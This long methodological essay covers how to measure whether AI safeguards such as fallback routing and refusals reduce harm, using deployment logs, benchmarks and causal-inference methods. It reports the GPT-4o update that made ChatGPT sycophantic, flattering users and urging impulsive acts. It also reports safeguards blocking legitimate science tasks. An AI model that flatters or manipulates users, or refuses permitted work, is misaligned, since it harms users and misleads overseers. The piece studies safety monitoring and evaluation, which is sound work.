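Effective treatment can also make a high-risk group look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk ones treated as outpatients. One system learned from the records that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk of death. Without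 hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

The bias identity applies here too, with intensive care as S and ordinary care as W. The selection term is positive because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the benefit of intensive care is larger, so the naive difference is negative. The patients in intensive care did do better, but it is a mistake to attribute their low death rate to asthma and conclude that patients with asthma can safely go home.

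The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar errors that nobody had thought of, such as a rule that pregnancy lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate.

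Intensive care may not fully explain the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. The abstract of a talk on the same case, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and seek help faster. If so, some of them arrived at hospital with less advanced pneumonia, and their low death rate partly reflects earlier treatment.

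An AI developer could repeat the asthma error by training a new router on harm rates in old logs. If the old router had sent every high-severity request to S, and S had prevented 99% of the harm, only 0.1% of those requests would have caused harm, compared with 0.2% of ordinary requests under W. The new router would treat high-severity requests as safer and might send them to W, where 10% would cause harm. This wouldn't happen with the invented log's actual figures, because S only halves the harm and high-severity requests still look dangerous. The risk is greatest where a safeguard works very well and is applied to nearly every request of a particular kind. A router trained on severity as defined earlier, under a fixed safeguard, would avoid this error.

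### A benchmark result split by route

Harm rates by route may be unpublished, but pass rates by route are available for one capability benchmark. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on long professional tasks taken from projects experts had already completed. An agent works on a virtual computer and produces files, such as a spreadsheet or a 3D model, which scoring programs usually compare with a reference. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where its safeguards could hand a task to Opus 4.8. The paper gives the overall pass rates, and The Batch reports them by route.

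| Run in Claude Code | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it answered itself | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, all tasks | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone, all tasks | 15.8% |

The 5.2-point difference between the first two rows includes both the capability lost when Opus 4.8 takes over and a selection term, because the two rows cover different tasks. The selection term here reflects difficulty rather than severity, and it could easily be large enough to matter. Fable 5 passed 34.3% of the tasks in the easiest of the benchmark's three tiers and none in the hardest. If the diverted group contained 15 percentage points more of the hardest tasks, and correspondingly fewer of the easiest, its pass rate would be about 5 points lower with no change of model.

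The safeguards selected tasks by subject, which also affects difficulty. According to The Batch, the safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Average scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55% to 85%, and lowest in education, at under 25%. A router that selects scientific subjects could therefore select easier tasks as well as harder ones.

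A third model, GPT-5.5, provides a rough check. The Batch compares the 22.8% with a pass rate of 23.8% for GPT-5.5, apparently on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set. Fable 5's safeguards did not affect GPT-5.5, so if the diverted tasks had been much harder in general, GPT-5.5 should have done noticeably better on the remaining tasks than on the full set, but it did slightly worse. This suggests that the selection term was small and that the change of model may account for much of the difference, though tasks that are equally hard for GPT-5.5 may not be equally hard for Fable 5.

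The public benchmark has only about 150 tasks, which is too few to conclude much more. If the safeguards diverted 35% of them, the share that The Batch says Fable 5 refused, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about seven percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. But diverting 35% would give an overall rate of 21.0% instead of 22.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, which would make the comparison even noisier.

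The second and fourth rows of the table are not directly comparable either. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when run alone, and the diverted runs passed 17.6%. Some switches happened partway through a task, so Fable 5 may have done useful work before Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may also have suited Opus 4.8 slightly better than the rest, or the 1.8-point difference may be due to chance.

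In a benchmark, unlike a deployment log, every model attempts every task, so an analyst can check for this distortion. Sun and colleagues chart each system's score on each task. With a list of the diverted tasks, an analyst could compare how Opus 4.8 alone scored on those tasks and on the rest. This would measure how much the two groups differ in difficulty for a single model.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, avoided selection effects by scoring the same questions in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards blocked, according to The Batch. It scored 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. Difficulty can't explain the 37.6-point gap, because both scores cover the same questions. The gap is the share of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

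These figures describe models from June 2026, and newer ones do much better. On a later version of Agents' Last Exam with 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists Claude Opus 5.5 with a pass rate of 43.4%. More importantly for comparing safeguards, pass rates measure capability, not harm. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are legitimate work, so a failure after a switch to Opus 4.8 is a drawback of the safeguard. If a user asks for working malware, the fallback reduces harm when it fails to produce any, so a low pass rate on such requests would count in its favour. A developer could use benchmarks to estimate how much the fallback hinders legitimate users, but would need data on dangerous requests to estimate how much harm it prevents.

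## Harms that logs miss or count unevenly

The calculations so far assume that the log records every harm correctly. If it doesn't, a comparison of S with W can be wrong even when both safeguards received equally severe requests. Matching similar requests or assigning safeguards at random makes the requests comparable, but doesn't change how the developer finds and counts harm.

### Blocked requests

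When a safeguard blocks a request, the log can't show what an answer would have led to. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem, in which whether the data include an outcome depends on an earlier decision. In its main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release a random sample of defendants.

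Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges in New York City. The records showed whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have, so the researchers could check the effect of jailing more people but not of releasing more. They got around this by using differences between judges, who received cases more or less by chance. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9%, and calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed more of them, riskiest first. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed hearings. By jailing the same number, the algorithm could have reduced missed hearings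 by 20.1%.

Deployment logs are one-sided in the same way. A developer can use them to estimate the effect of a stricter router, because the answers it would have blocked are on record, but not the effect of a looser one. The researchers' solution is harder to use here because a router usually applies one rule to everyone. It might work for human reviewers of flagged accounts, if some are more lenient than others and cases are assigned to them by rota.

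*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the uncertainty from missing outcomes grows with the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. Suppose S had blocked its 12,500 requests in the invented log, and a new router would answer 3,000 of them. Without further assumptions, these answers could cause from 0 to 3,000 harms, while the whole log contains only 371. Even if the developer knew the harm rate at each level of severity, the expected number of harms could range from 6, if all 3,000 requests were ordinary, to 300, if all were high-severity.

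The developer could narrow this range by generating the withheld answers privately and asking experts how harmful they would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) similarly uses expert guesses for patients whose treatment kept doctors from seeing whether they would have recovered without it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that arise only if the decision-maker accepts someone. A blocked user's intentions exist even if the log doesn't show them. But the user couldn't use the malware without getting it, so experts can only estimate whether the user would have succeeded.

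Random assignment helps, as long as the analyst includes blocked requests in the denominator. Suppose a developer assigns 10,000 requests at random to each safeguard, with the same mix of severity as the invented log. W answers all of them, and 118 exchanges (1.18%) end in harm. S blocks 2,000 ordinary requests and answers the rest exactly as W would, so 114 end in harm. An analyst who divides by the 8,000 answered requests gets a rate of 1.43%, and S looks worse than W although it prevented four harms. Dividing by all 10,000 gives 1.14%.

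This trial also shows how many blocks were unnecessary. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of requests that would end in harm if answered. S had four fewer harms, so it must have blocked four of those requests, and its other 1,996 blocks stopped harmless requests. A real trial of this size couldn't reliably detect a difference of four, but the reasoning holds for larger differences. D'Amour explains that, in general, a randomised trial can compare the mistakes of two live systems using only their refusal rates and observed harms.

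### Uneven detection

Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients selected for a more definitive test. AI developers may also look harder for harm in some places than in others. For example, OpenAI monitors higher-risk accounts on GPT-6 Astra more closely, so it may find more of the harm in those accounts.

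In an invented trial that isolates the effect, the developer assigns identical populations of requests to S and W, but reviewers examine the exchanges under S much more closely.

| Invented trial | S | W |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful exchanges | 50 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful exchanges in the log | 40 | 20 |
| True harm rate | 0.5% | 1.0% |
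| Logged harm rate | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Safeguard S halves the harm that occurs under W, but reviewers log twice as much harm under S because they are four times as likely to catch it. This looks like confounding by severity, yet the requests are equally severe under both safeguards, so there is no difference in severity to adjust for. The logged rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of harms that reviewers catch, so S would look better only if reviewers were less than twice as likely to catch a harm under S as under W.

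False alarms can distort the comparison even more, because harm is rare. If reviewers also labeled 1% of the harmless exchanges under S as harmful, they would add about 100 false cases to the 40 real ones.

Unequal detection can also favour S. Developers often use language models to grade outcomes, and a grader may miss more harm in answers with a different style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as style could raise a grader's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it passes as safe, by up to 0.24. Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful answers from the usual model and 44% of those from the fallback. If 1% of each model's answers were harmful, the log would show 0.8% for the usual model and 0.56% for the fallback. The fallback would seem to prevent 30% of the harm even though both models produced harmful answers at the same rate.

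Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025, *Safer or Luckier?*) tested 11 language models as safety graders and found that apologetic wording alone could shift the models' preferences by up to 98%. Refusals often contain apologies, so a safeguard that refuses more may get different grades partly because of its wording.

### A classifier that grades its own decisions

Eiras and colleagues note that developers use language models both as live safeguards and to evaluate safety. If the same classifier routes requests and grades the outcomes, any harm it can't detect goes uncounted on both routes. In the invented log, 200 of the 371 harmful exchanges under W came from high-severity requests that the router had left there. If the classifier had failed to detect the danger in those requests, it might well miss the resulting harm too. If it missed all 200 cases, W's logged harm rate would fall from 0.42% to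 0.20%.

The error is more serious if S filters the model's answers with the same classifier that is used to grade them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers under W are harmful and the classifier flags 60 of them. S uses the same model but blocks every answer the classifier flags, which leaves 40 harmful answers. If the classifier then grades the answers in a randomised trial, it will find 60 harmful answers under W and none under S. S will therefore appear to prevent all of the harmful answers, although it prevents only 60% of them.

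A grader may be unreliable even when it is a different model from the one it grades. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), models from the same family often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge, so one may approve another's errors because neither can recognise them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns of a conflict of interest when a model grades safety-filtered versions of itself or of a close relative. This could affect a developer that uses one of its own models to compare two others.

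### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

A log may show the answer to a request but not what the user did with it. Someone might use malware weeks after getting the code, or get the code from another company's model after a refusal. A user in distress might gradually become dependent on a chatbot even though no single conversation looks harmful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that researchers can rarely measure the ideal outcome, so they have to consider how closely the outcome they can measure approximates it.

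In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests, which give users different versions of a product, normally at random. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that such tests used measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and usage patterns. These measures were a poor approximation of harm. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

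OpenAI doesn't describe how it assigned users in these A/B tests, but even random assignment wouldn't have fixed the problem, because people can like an agreeable answer that is bad for them. The tests may have measured users' approval correctly and still missed the harm. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the tests partly measured whether the model had become better at getting the kind of approval it was trained to get. This is similar to using a classifier to evaluate its own decisions.

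In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, so some of it was visible quickly, and a longer test with the same measures might still have missed it.

### Ways to measure harm more fairly

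A developer can reduce these errors by deciding before a comparison what counts as harm, how long to follow users and how to grade the results. This should include the grader's exact instructions, because *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that changing them can alter the reported rate of harmful answers even with the same grader. Deciding in advance prevents the developer from choosing whichever measure favours a safeguard, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to include. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

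The same grader should assess both routes without knowing which safeguard handled each exchange. OpenAI followed the first part of this advice in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which used the same kind of automated grading for the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of answers that met OpenAI's mental health policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built this test after the August version launched, around cases its existing models handled poorly, and then ran the August version on it. That version's low score may therefore partly reflect the choice of cases, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

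Hiding the route from a grader is difficult because the style of an answer may give it away even after the developer removes model names and notices about a switch. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining the verdicts of several models made grading more reliable but didn't eliminate the influence of wording. Clearer instructions may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. Graders also seem less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compared six models on about 350 prompts.

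A shared grader can still detect harm unevenly, so people should check a random sample from each route, including exchanges graded as harmless. Frauen and colleagues describe methods that combine many automated grades with a small set of human ones. They note that without reliable human labels, grading more exchanges only makes the biased estimate more precise. The simplest correction adds the average difference between the human and automated grades in the sample to the logged rate.

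In the invented trial on uneven detection, suppose experts check 2,000 exchanges from each route and recognise every harm. Under W they would find about 20 harmful exchanges, including 16 that the original reviewers had missed, which raises the rate from the logged 0.2% to the true 1.0%. Under S they would find about 10, including 2 missed ones, which raises the rate from 0.4% to 0.5%. S is better on the corrected rates, but the estimated difference is imprecise because it depends on so few missed cases. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The correction would also fail if the experts missed the same harms as the original reviewers, and it can't cover exchanges the developer didn't keep.

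The developer should report refusals and harms separately, both as shares of all the requests assigned to each safeguard. A safeguard that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero within the product but would be useless. D'Amour points out that a loan default mostly hurts the lender, while an unnecessary rejection hurts the applicant. Similarly, a needless AI refusal mainly hurts the user, whereas misuse may hurt someone else. Separate figures let readers decide how to weigh refusals against harms, whereas a single safety score would hide both.

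## Matching and weighting on recorded risk

Confounding by severity remains even after harm is graded fairly. Matching and weighting try to address it by comparing requests that looked alike in the log before the router acted. Both methods assume that, among requests with the same recorded features, the router's choice was unrelated to how much harm would have followed. They also need overlap. The analyst must choose which requests to include before adjusting, and a mistake in that choice can cause errors that adjustment doesn't remove.

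### Describing the trial first

Epidemiologists often begin by writing down the randomised trial they would have run if they could, and then imitate it with the records they have. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* lists what the protocol of such a "target trial" should contain. For the invented log, it might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Choice for the invented log |
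|---|---|
| Eligible requests | Requests that the router could have sent to either safeguard |
| Safeguards compared | S (the fallback answers) and W (the usual model answers) |
| Assignment | As if by lot among requests of equal recorded severity |
| Start | The moment the router decides |
| Outcome | A harmful exchange, graded without knowledge of the route |
| Effect | The average effect, and the effect on the treated |
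| Analysis | Weighting by propensity, with matching as a check |

When an analyst compares fallbacks with ordinary answers, the first row excludes distillation attempts, for example, because Claude Opus 5 blocks them outright and the log contains no similar attempts that a fallback answered. It also excludes requests from API customers who never configured a fallback. Under the checklist by Langan and colleagues, researchers should report their entry criteria in the order they applied them and state whether one patient could enter a study several times. One user can enter a log hundreds of times, and a hundred requests from one attacker are much weaker evidence than single requests from a hundred attackers.

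Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain that eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up should all fall at the same moment, as they do in a trial. They cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias because these moments did not line up. In one demonstration, researchers analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. A careless analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would mean that the treatment cut the death rate by almost half. When the researchers copied the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12, which agreed with the trial's result.

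The careless analysis suffered from "immortal time", a period in which treated patients cannot die because they had to survive it to count as treated. Suppose an analyst assigns a conversation to S if it ever switched to the fallback. If the usual model gives a harmful answer in the third message and the user leaves before any switch, the harm counts against W. Conversations under S, however, had to last long enough to be switched. The analyst can fix this by starting both groups at the same event, such as the first message above a certain risk score, and classifying each conversation by what the router did with that message.

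This doesn't work if the safeguards differ only later in the conversation, as in a comparison of "switch within ten messages" with "never switch". Hansford and colleagues describe a method for such cases. The analyst copies each conversation into both groups and stops following a copy once the conversation departs from that group's rule. The analyst then gives the remaining copies extra weight to stand in for similar ones that were dropped.

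Accounts that have been under S for months cause a different problem, because the users most likely to misuse the model may already have left or lost access. Something similar happened in research on hormone therapy. In an observational study, women already taking it seemed to have less heart disease than women who weren't, but a later randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started therapy with women who didn't, and found an increase similar to the trial's. The first comparison had tended to leave out women whom the therapy had already harmed.

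The analyst should settle these choices before looking at harm rates. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends writing a protocol, then documenting and justifying any later change. The TARGET guideline, described in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, has a 21-item checklist for reporting studies of this kind. But even a good protocol can't supply missing data, so researchers can never be sure they have imitated randomisation, as *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* cautions.

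### Choosing features recorded before routing

The analyst can adjust for anything fixed before the router acted, including the prompt, attached files, earlier messages, the account's history and the classifier's score. Adjusting for things that come after routing, such as the length of the reply, the user's next message or a later suspension, can create a difference where none exists. It can also hide part of a safeguard's effect, for example when the analyst adjusts for technical detail in a reply.

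In a hypothetical trial, a developer randomly assigns 2,000 conversations to S and 2,000 to W. Half the users in each group are determined and half are casual. Determined users cause harm 10% of the time under either safeguard and casual users never do, so each group has 100 harmful conversations and S has no effect on harm relative to W. Under W, everyone sends a second message. Under S, half the casual users leave before sending one because the answers disappoint them. An analyst who looks only at conversations with a second message finds 100 harmful conversations out of 2,000 under W (5%) and 100 out of 1,500 under S (6.7%). The rate is a third higher under S only because S drove away users who would not have caused harm.

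Matching on a summary of the whole conversation can introduce the same error unnoticed, because the summary includes the answers, which the safeguard affected. A risk score of the usual model's draft is safe to use if the system records it for every request before deciding the route, but a score of the final answer isn't.

Some features recorded before routing are better left out too. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, warn that adjusting for a feature that affects the outcome only through the treatment can amplify any bias from unrecorded confounders. In a deployment log, the version of the classifier running on a particular cloud platform might be such a feature, because it changes where requests go but may have no other connection with harm. Once the analyst holds the version fixed, hidden severity accounts for a larger share of the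 remaining variation in routing.

### Stratifying and weighting

If the invented log records severity correctly, the simplest adjustment is to compare S with W separately among high-severity and ordinary requests, and then average the results in the proportions of the whole log. High-severity requests make up 10% of it:

> S: (10% × 5%) + (90% × 0.1%) = 0.50% + 0.09% = 0.59%
>
> W: (10% × 10%) + (90% × 0.2%) = 1.00% + 0.18% = 1.18%

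These match the true rates given earlier, so the difference of −0.59 points is the correct average effect.

Dozens of features would create too many groups to average this way, so analysts often weight requests by propensity instead. Each request gets a weight of one divided by its probability of receiving the safeguard it got. An ordinary request had a 5% chance of going to S, so each one sent there represents 20 ordinary requests in the full log.

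| Requests (invented log) | Harmful exchanges | Chance of this safeguard | Weight | Weighted harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, high severity | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 |
| S, ordinary | 4.5 | 5% | 20 | 90 |
| W, high severity | 200 | 20% | 5 | 1,000 |
| W, ordinary | 171 | 95% | 1.05 | 180 |

The weighted harms come to 590 for S and 1,180 for W. Divided by 100,000 requests, they again give 0.59% and 1.18%.

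Different weights give the effect on the treated. Requests under S keep a weight of one, and each request under W gets a weight equal to its chance of S divided by its chance of W. This weight is 4 for high-severity requests and about 0.053 for ordinary ones. The weighted harms under W are 800 + 9 = 809, or 6.47% of 12,500, compared with the 3.24% observed under S. The difference is −3.24 points, which is the correct effect on the treated.

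Large weights make the result depend on very few events. S has only four or five harmful exchanges among ordinary requests, but each counts 20 times, so they contribute about three quarters of the sampling variance in S's estimated rate. The 400 harmful exchanges among high-severity requests contribute the rest.

Analysts commonly stabilize weighted estimates in two ways. The first is to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. The two are equal in the table but can differ substantially when propensities are estimated. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, note that this usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias. The second is to limit extreme propensities. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals covered in the next section, raises values below 0.02 to 0.02 and lowers values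 above 0.98 to 0.98. If a request sent to S had a 0.5% chance of going there, its weight would fall from 200 to 50. The estimate becomes less erratic but no longer fully represents such requests.

### Matching

Matching pairs each request under S with a similar one under W and compares the outcomes. It is easier to explain than weighting, and people can read the pairs. But it can change which requests the result describes.

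In the invented log, S handled 8,000 high-severity requests and W only 2,000. If the analyst uses each W request once, 6,000 of S's high-severity requests have no match. The other 2,000 and all 4,500 of S's ordinary requests can be matched, which makes 6,500 pairs. In these pairs, S produced 104.5 harmful exchanges (1.61%) and W produced 209 (3.22%). The difference is −1.61 percentage points, about half the true effect on the treated of −3.24.

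The estimate of −1.61 is correct for the 6,500 matched requests, but only 31% of them are high-severity, compared with 64% of all the requests S handled. A developer who relied on this estimate to decide whether to switch S off would badly underestimate the consequences, because matching discarded most of the requests where S helps the most.

The analyst can recover −3.24 by matching each high-severity request under W to four under S. Because this uses only 2,000 high-severity controls, the standard error of W's rate among them is twice what 8,000 separate controls would give. Forcing a match for every request without reusing controls, however poor the match, is worse. If the 6,000 leftover high-severity requests under S were paired with ordinary ones under W, W's rate in the matched set would be 1.77%, and S, at 3.24%, would again look harmful.

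Matching can discard a large part of a study's data. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) matched posts that displayed a fact-checking note one-to-one with posts that didn't, and the sample fell from 237,672 posts to 72,136. Only the loss of posts with notes would change which posts the effect on the treated describes, so analysts should report the losses from each group separately.

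### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting needs a good model of routing. The alternative is a model of harm, which predicts each request's harm rate under S and under W from its features and averages the predictions over the whole log. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the formula for one treatment at a time. In the notation of the invented log, the estimated harm rate under S is:

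> average over all requests of [ m(X) + T × (Y − m(X)) ÷ e(X) ]

X is the recorded features of a request, and m(X) is the harm rate that the outcome model predicts for it under S. The formula uses this prediction for every request, including those that went to W. T is 1 if the request went to S and 0 if it didn't, so the second term applies only to requests with a known outcome under S. For these, Y − m(X) is the model's error. Dividing by the propensity e(X) weights the error so that it also represents similar requests that went to W. The rate under W has the same formula with its own outcome model, 1 − T in place of T, and 1 − e(X) in place of e(X).

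Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts S's raw rate of 3.24% for every request. Among the high-severity requests under S, it predicts 259 harmful exchanges when there were 400. That is 141 too low, which adds 176 to the correction after weighting by 1.25. Among the ordinary requests, it predicts 146 when there were 4.5. That is 141 too high, which subtracts 2,822 after weighting by 20. The total correction is −2,646 per 100,000 requests, or −2.65 percentage points, which brings 3.24% down to the true 0.59%.

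The estimate is also correct when only the outcome model is right. If the analyst wrongly gives every request a propensity of 12.5%, the outcome model's errors still cancel out at each level of severity, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 0.59%. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* makes the same argument in general terms. A correct outcome model makes the correction zero, and a correct propensity model makes the correction cancel the outcome model's bias.

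"Doubly" therefore means protected against a mistake in either model, but not in both. If both models omit severity, the formula returns the naive 3.24%. *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* warns that when both are wrong, the combined estimate may be even more biased than one from a single method. The formula also doesn't help with hidden severity, since both models use the same recorded features. Zhang and colleagues compared four doubly robust methods in simulations and found that these methods generally gave better protection against a wrong model, but they assumed throughout that the data included every confounder. A developer may find the propensity model easier to get right, because the developer wrote the router's rules.

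### Checking balance

After weighting or matching, the analyst should check that the two groups look alike. The usual measure is the standardised difference, the difference between the groups' averages divided by their typical standard deviation. In the invented log before weighting, 64% of requests under S and 2.3% under W are high-severity, a standardised difference of about 1.7, which correct weighting reduces to zero.

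Many researchers treat a difference below 0.1 as negligible. *A Warm Welcome Matters!* (2017), a study of support in an online weight-loss forum, used this threshold. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (2022) applied it to the words in online groups' titles and descriptions. After matching groups that did and didn't require post approval, it found differences below 0.1 in all 194 word categories.

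This limit may be too loose for comparing safeguards. If high-severity requests are about 10% of the log, a standardised difference of 0.1 would allow them to make up 11.5% of the adjusted S group and 8.5% of the W group. At the invented harm rates, S would then have a harm rate of 0.66% and W 1.03%, and the apparent benefit would shrink from 0.59 percentage points to 0.37. When a small class of requests causes most of the harm, the analyst should compare that class's share of each group directly and expect the shares to match much more closely than this limit requires.

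### Matching on text

Two requests with the same risk score can be very different. A question about a toxin and a request for exploit code might both score 0.7. If the developer uses a lower threshold for biology, the first goes to S and the second to W, and matching on the score then compares biology requests under S with cybersecurity requests under W.

A milder problem is that two cases with the same propensity may have nothing else in common. Roberts and colleagues point out that matching on propensity might pair a post about protests with a pornographic one because censors were equally likely to remove either. In theory, matching on a correct propensity still balances the groups on average, but a reader who sees such a pair can't tell whether the method is working as intended or has failed.

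Analysts therefore use the text itself. Earlier studies reviewed in *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) often reduced posts to word counts. With embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, analysts can also match requests that express the same idea in different words. *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026) matched Reddit posts within the same forum, month and emotion category, choosing the partner with the most similar embedding. An analyst of safeguards could likewise require prompts to share a subject, classifier version and account type before comparing their embeddings.

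The closest matches are near-duplicates, such as one jailbreak prompt that many users copy. Roberts and colleagues looked for pairs like this on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, to learn how censorship affects users. The censors tried to remove every sensitive post but missed some, so some censored posts had near-duplicates that stayed up. The researchers matched posts on 100 topics, wording associated with censorship, the date, and the user's earlier posting and censorship rates. They began with 4,685 users and ended with 879 matched posts.

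Of the censored users' later posts, 0.9% led to a "permission denied" message and 25% no longer existed, compared with 0.4% and 20% for the other users. Censored users did not post less. The researchers could not tell whether censors had started watching these users or the users had turned to more sensitive subjects. Compared with the full set, a larger share of the matched posts was about environmental protests and a smaller share was about human rights lawyers.

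Some of the published pairs match more closely than others. In one, two users posted the same news report about a weightlifter's failure at the Olympics, and the only difference was that the uncensored post added a comment blaming the media. In another, the censored post is a furious account of residents refusing to serve police, while its partner reads like an official notice that the authorities had cancelled an industrial project. Both posts concern protests in the city of Shifang, but a censor could easily tell them apart. Roberts and colleagues recommend reading matched pairs for this reason. A reader checking pairs from safeguard logs might find a request to write a phishing email matched with a request for staff training about phishing.

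The researchers also tested text matching on data where they knew the true effect. They used real academic articles, but simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether an article used quantitative methods, and hid that label from the matching method. Over 1,000 simulations, text matching removed about 80% of the bias in the naive comparison, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 83% of the time.

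The choice of representation can change the conclusion. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) reanalysed the Weibo data by having a language model reproduce each post and recording the model's internal activations. They then trained a neural network to keep the information that predicted the outcome and discard what predicted only the treatment. Using 75,324 posts, they found that censorship did make users post less, and that it raised later censorship by much more than the original study had estimated. When they replaced the activations with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an older and smaller model, censorship seemed to reduce later censorship. No randomised experiment shows which answer is right, but an analyst who tried only one representation wouldn't know that the answer depended on it.

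Richer text data also make overlap harder to find. If the classifier applies a strict rule and the analyst records all its inputs, those inputs completely determine the route, so identical requests never get different safeguards. Some near-identical requests still will, and the analyst has to find out why. Comparing them may be close to fair if two cloud platforms were running different versions of the classifier, but not if the router used information missing from the analyst's data. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to adjust for routing between models.

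### When the recorded risk is noisy

The calculations on the invented log have so far used true severity. Suppose the router still assigns requests by true severity, perhaps because it can read files and account histories, but the analyst's extract has only a simple risk flag. The flag marks 80% of high-severity requests and 5% of ordinary ones.

| Requests (invented log) | Number | Harm rate under S | Harm rate under W |
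|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,500 | 4.83% | 2.87% |
| Not flagged | 87,500 | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| Average, weighted by number | 100,000 | 1.86% | 0.58% |

Adjustment lowers the ratio of harm under S to harm under W from 7.6 to 3.2, so S still looks worse even though it halves the harm. S looks worse in both rows because its requests are more severe than W's within each row. Among flagged requests, 97% of those under S are high severity, compared with 27% under W. Among unflagged requests, the shares are 27% and 0.5%. Weighting, matching and the doubly robust formula would all fail in the same way if they relied on this flag.

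The flag's errors would not bias the comparison if the router had assigned requests using the same flag. Flagged requests would then go to S or W regardless of their true severity, so adjusting for the flag would give the right answer. An analyst should therefore try to obtain the exact score the router used when it assigned each request, even if a newer classifier would predict harm better.

*Probabilistic Matching* (2017) reports a similar failure with real data on 782 Weibo users. It examined whether links in messages affected how often people reposted them, with an error-prone label for spammers as a confounder. A standard matching method left the groups with very different shares of spammers and led to the false conclusion that links had no significant effect.

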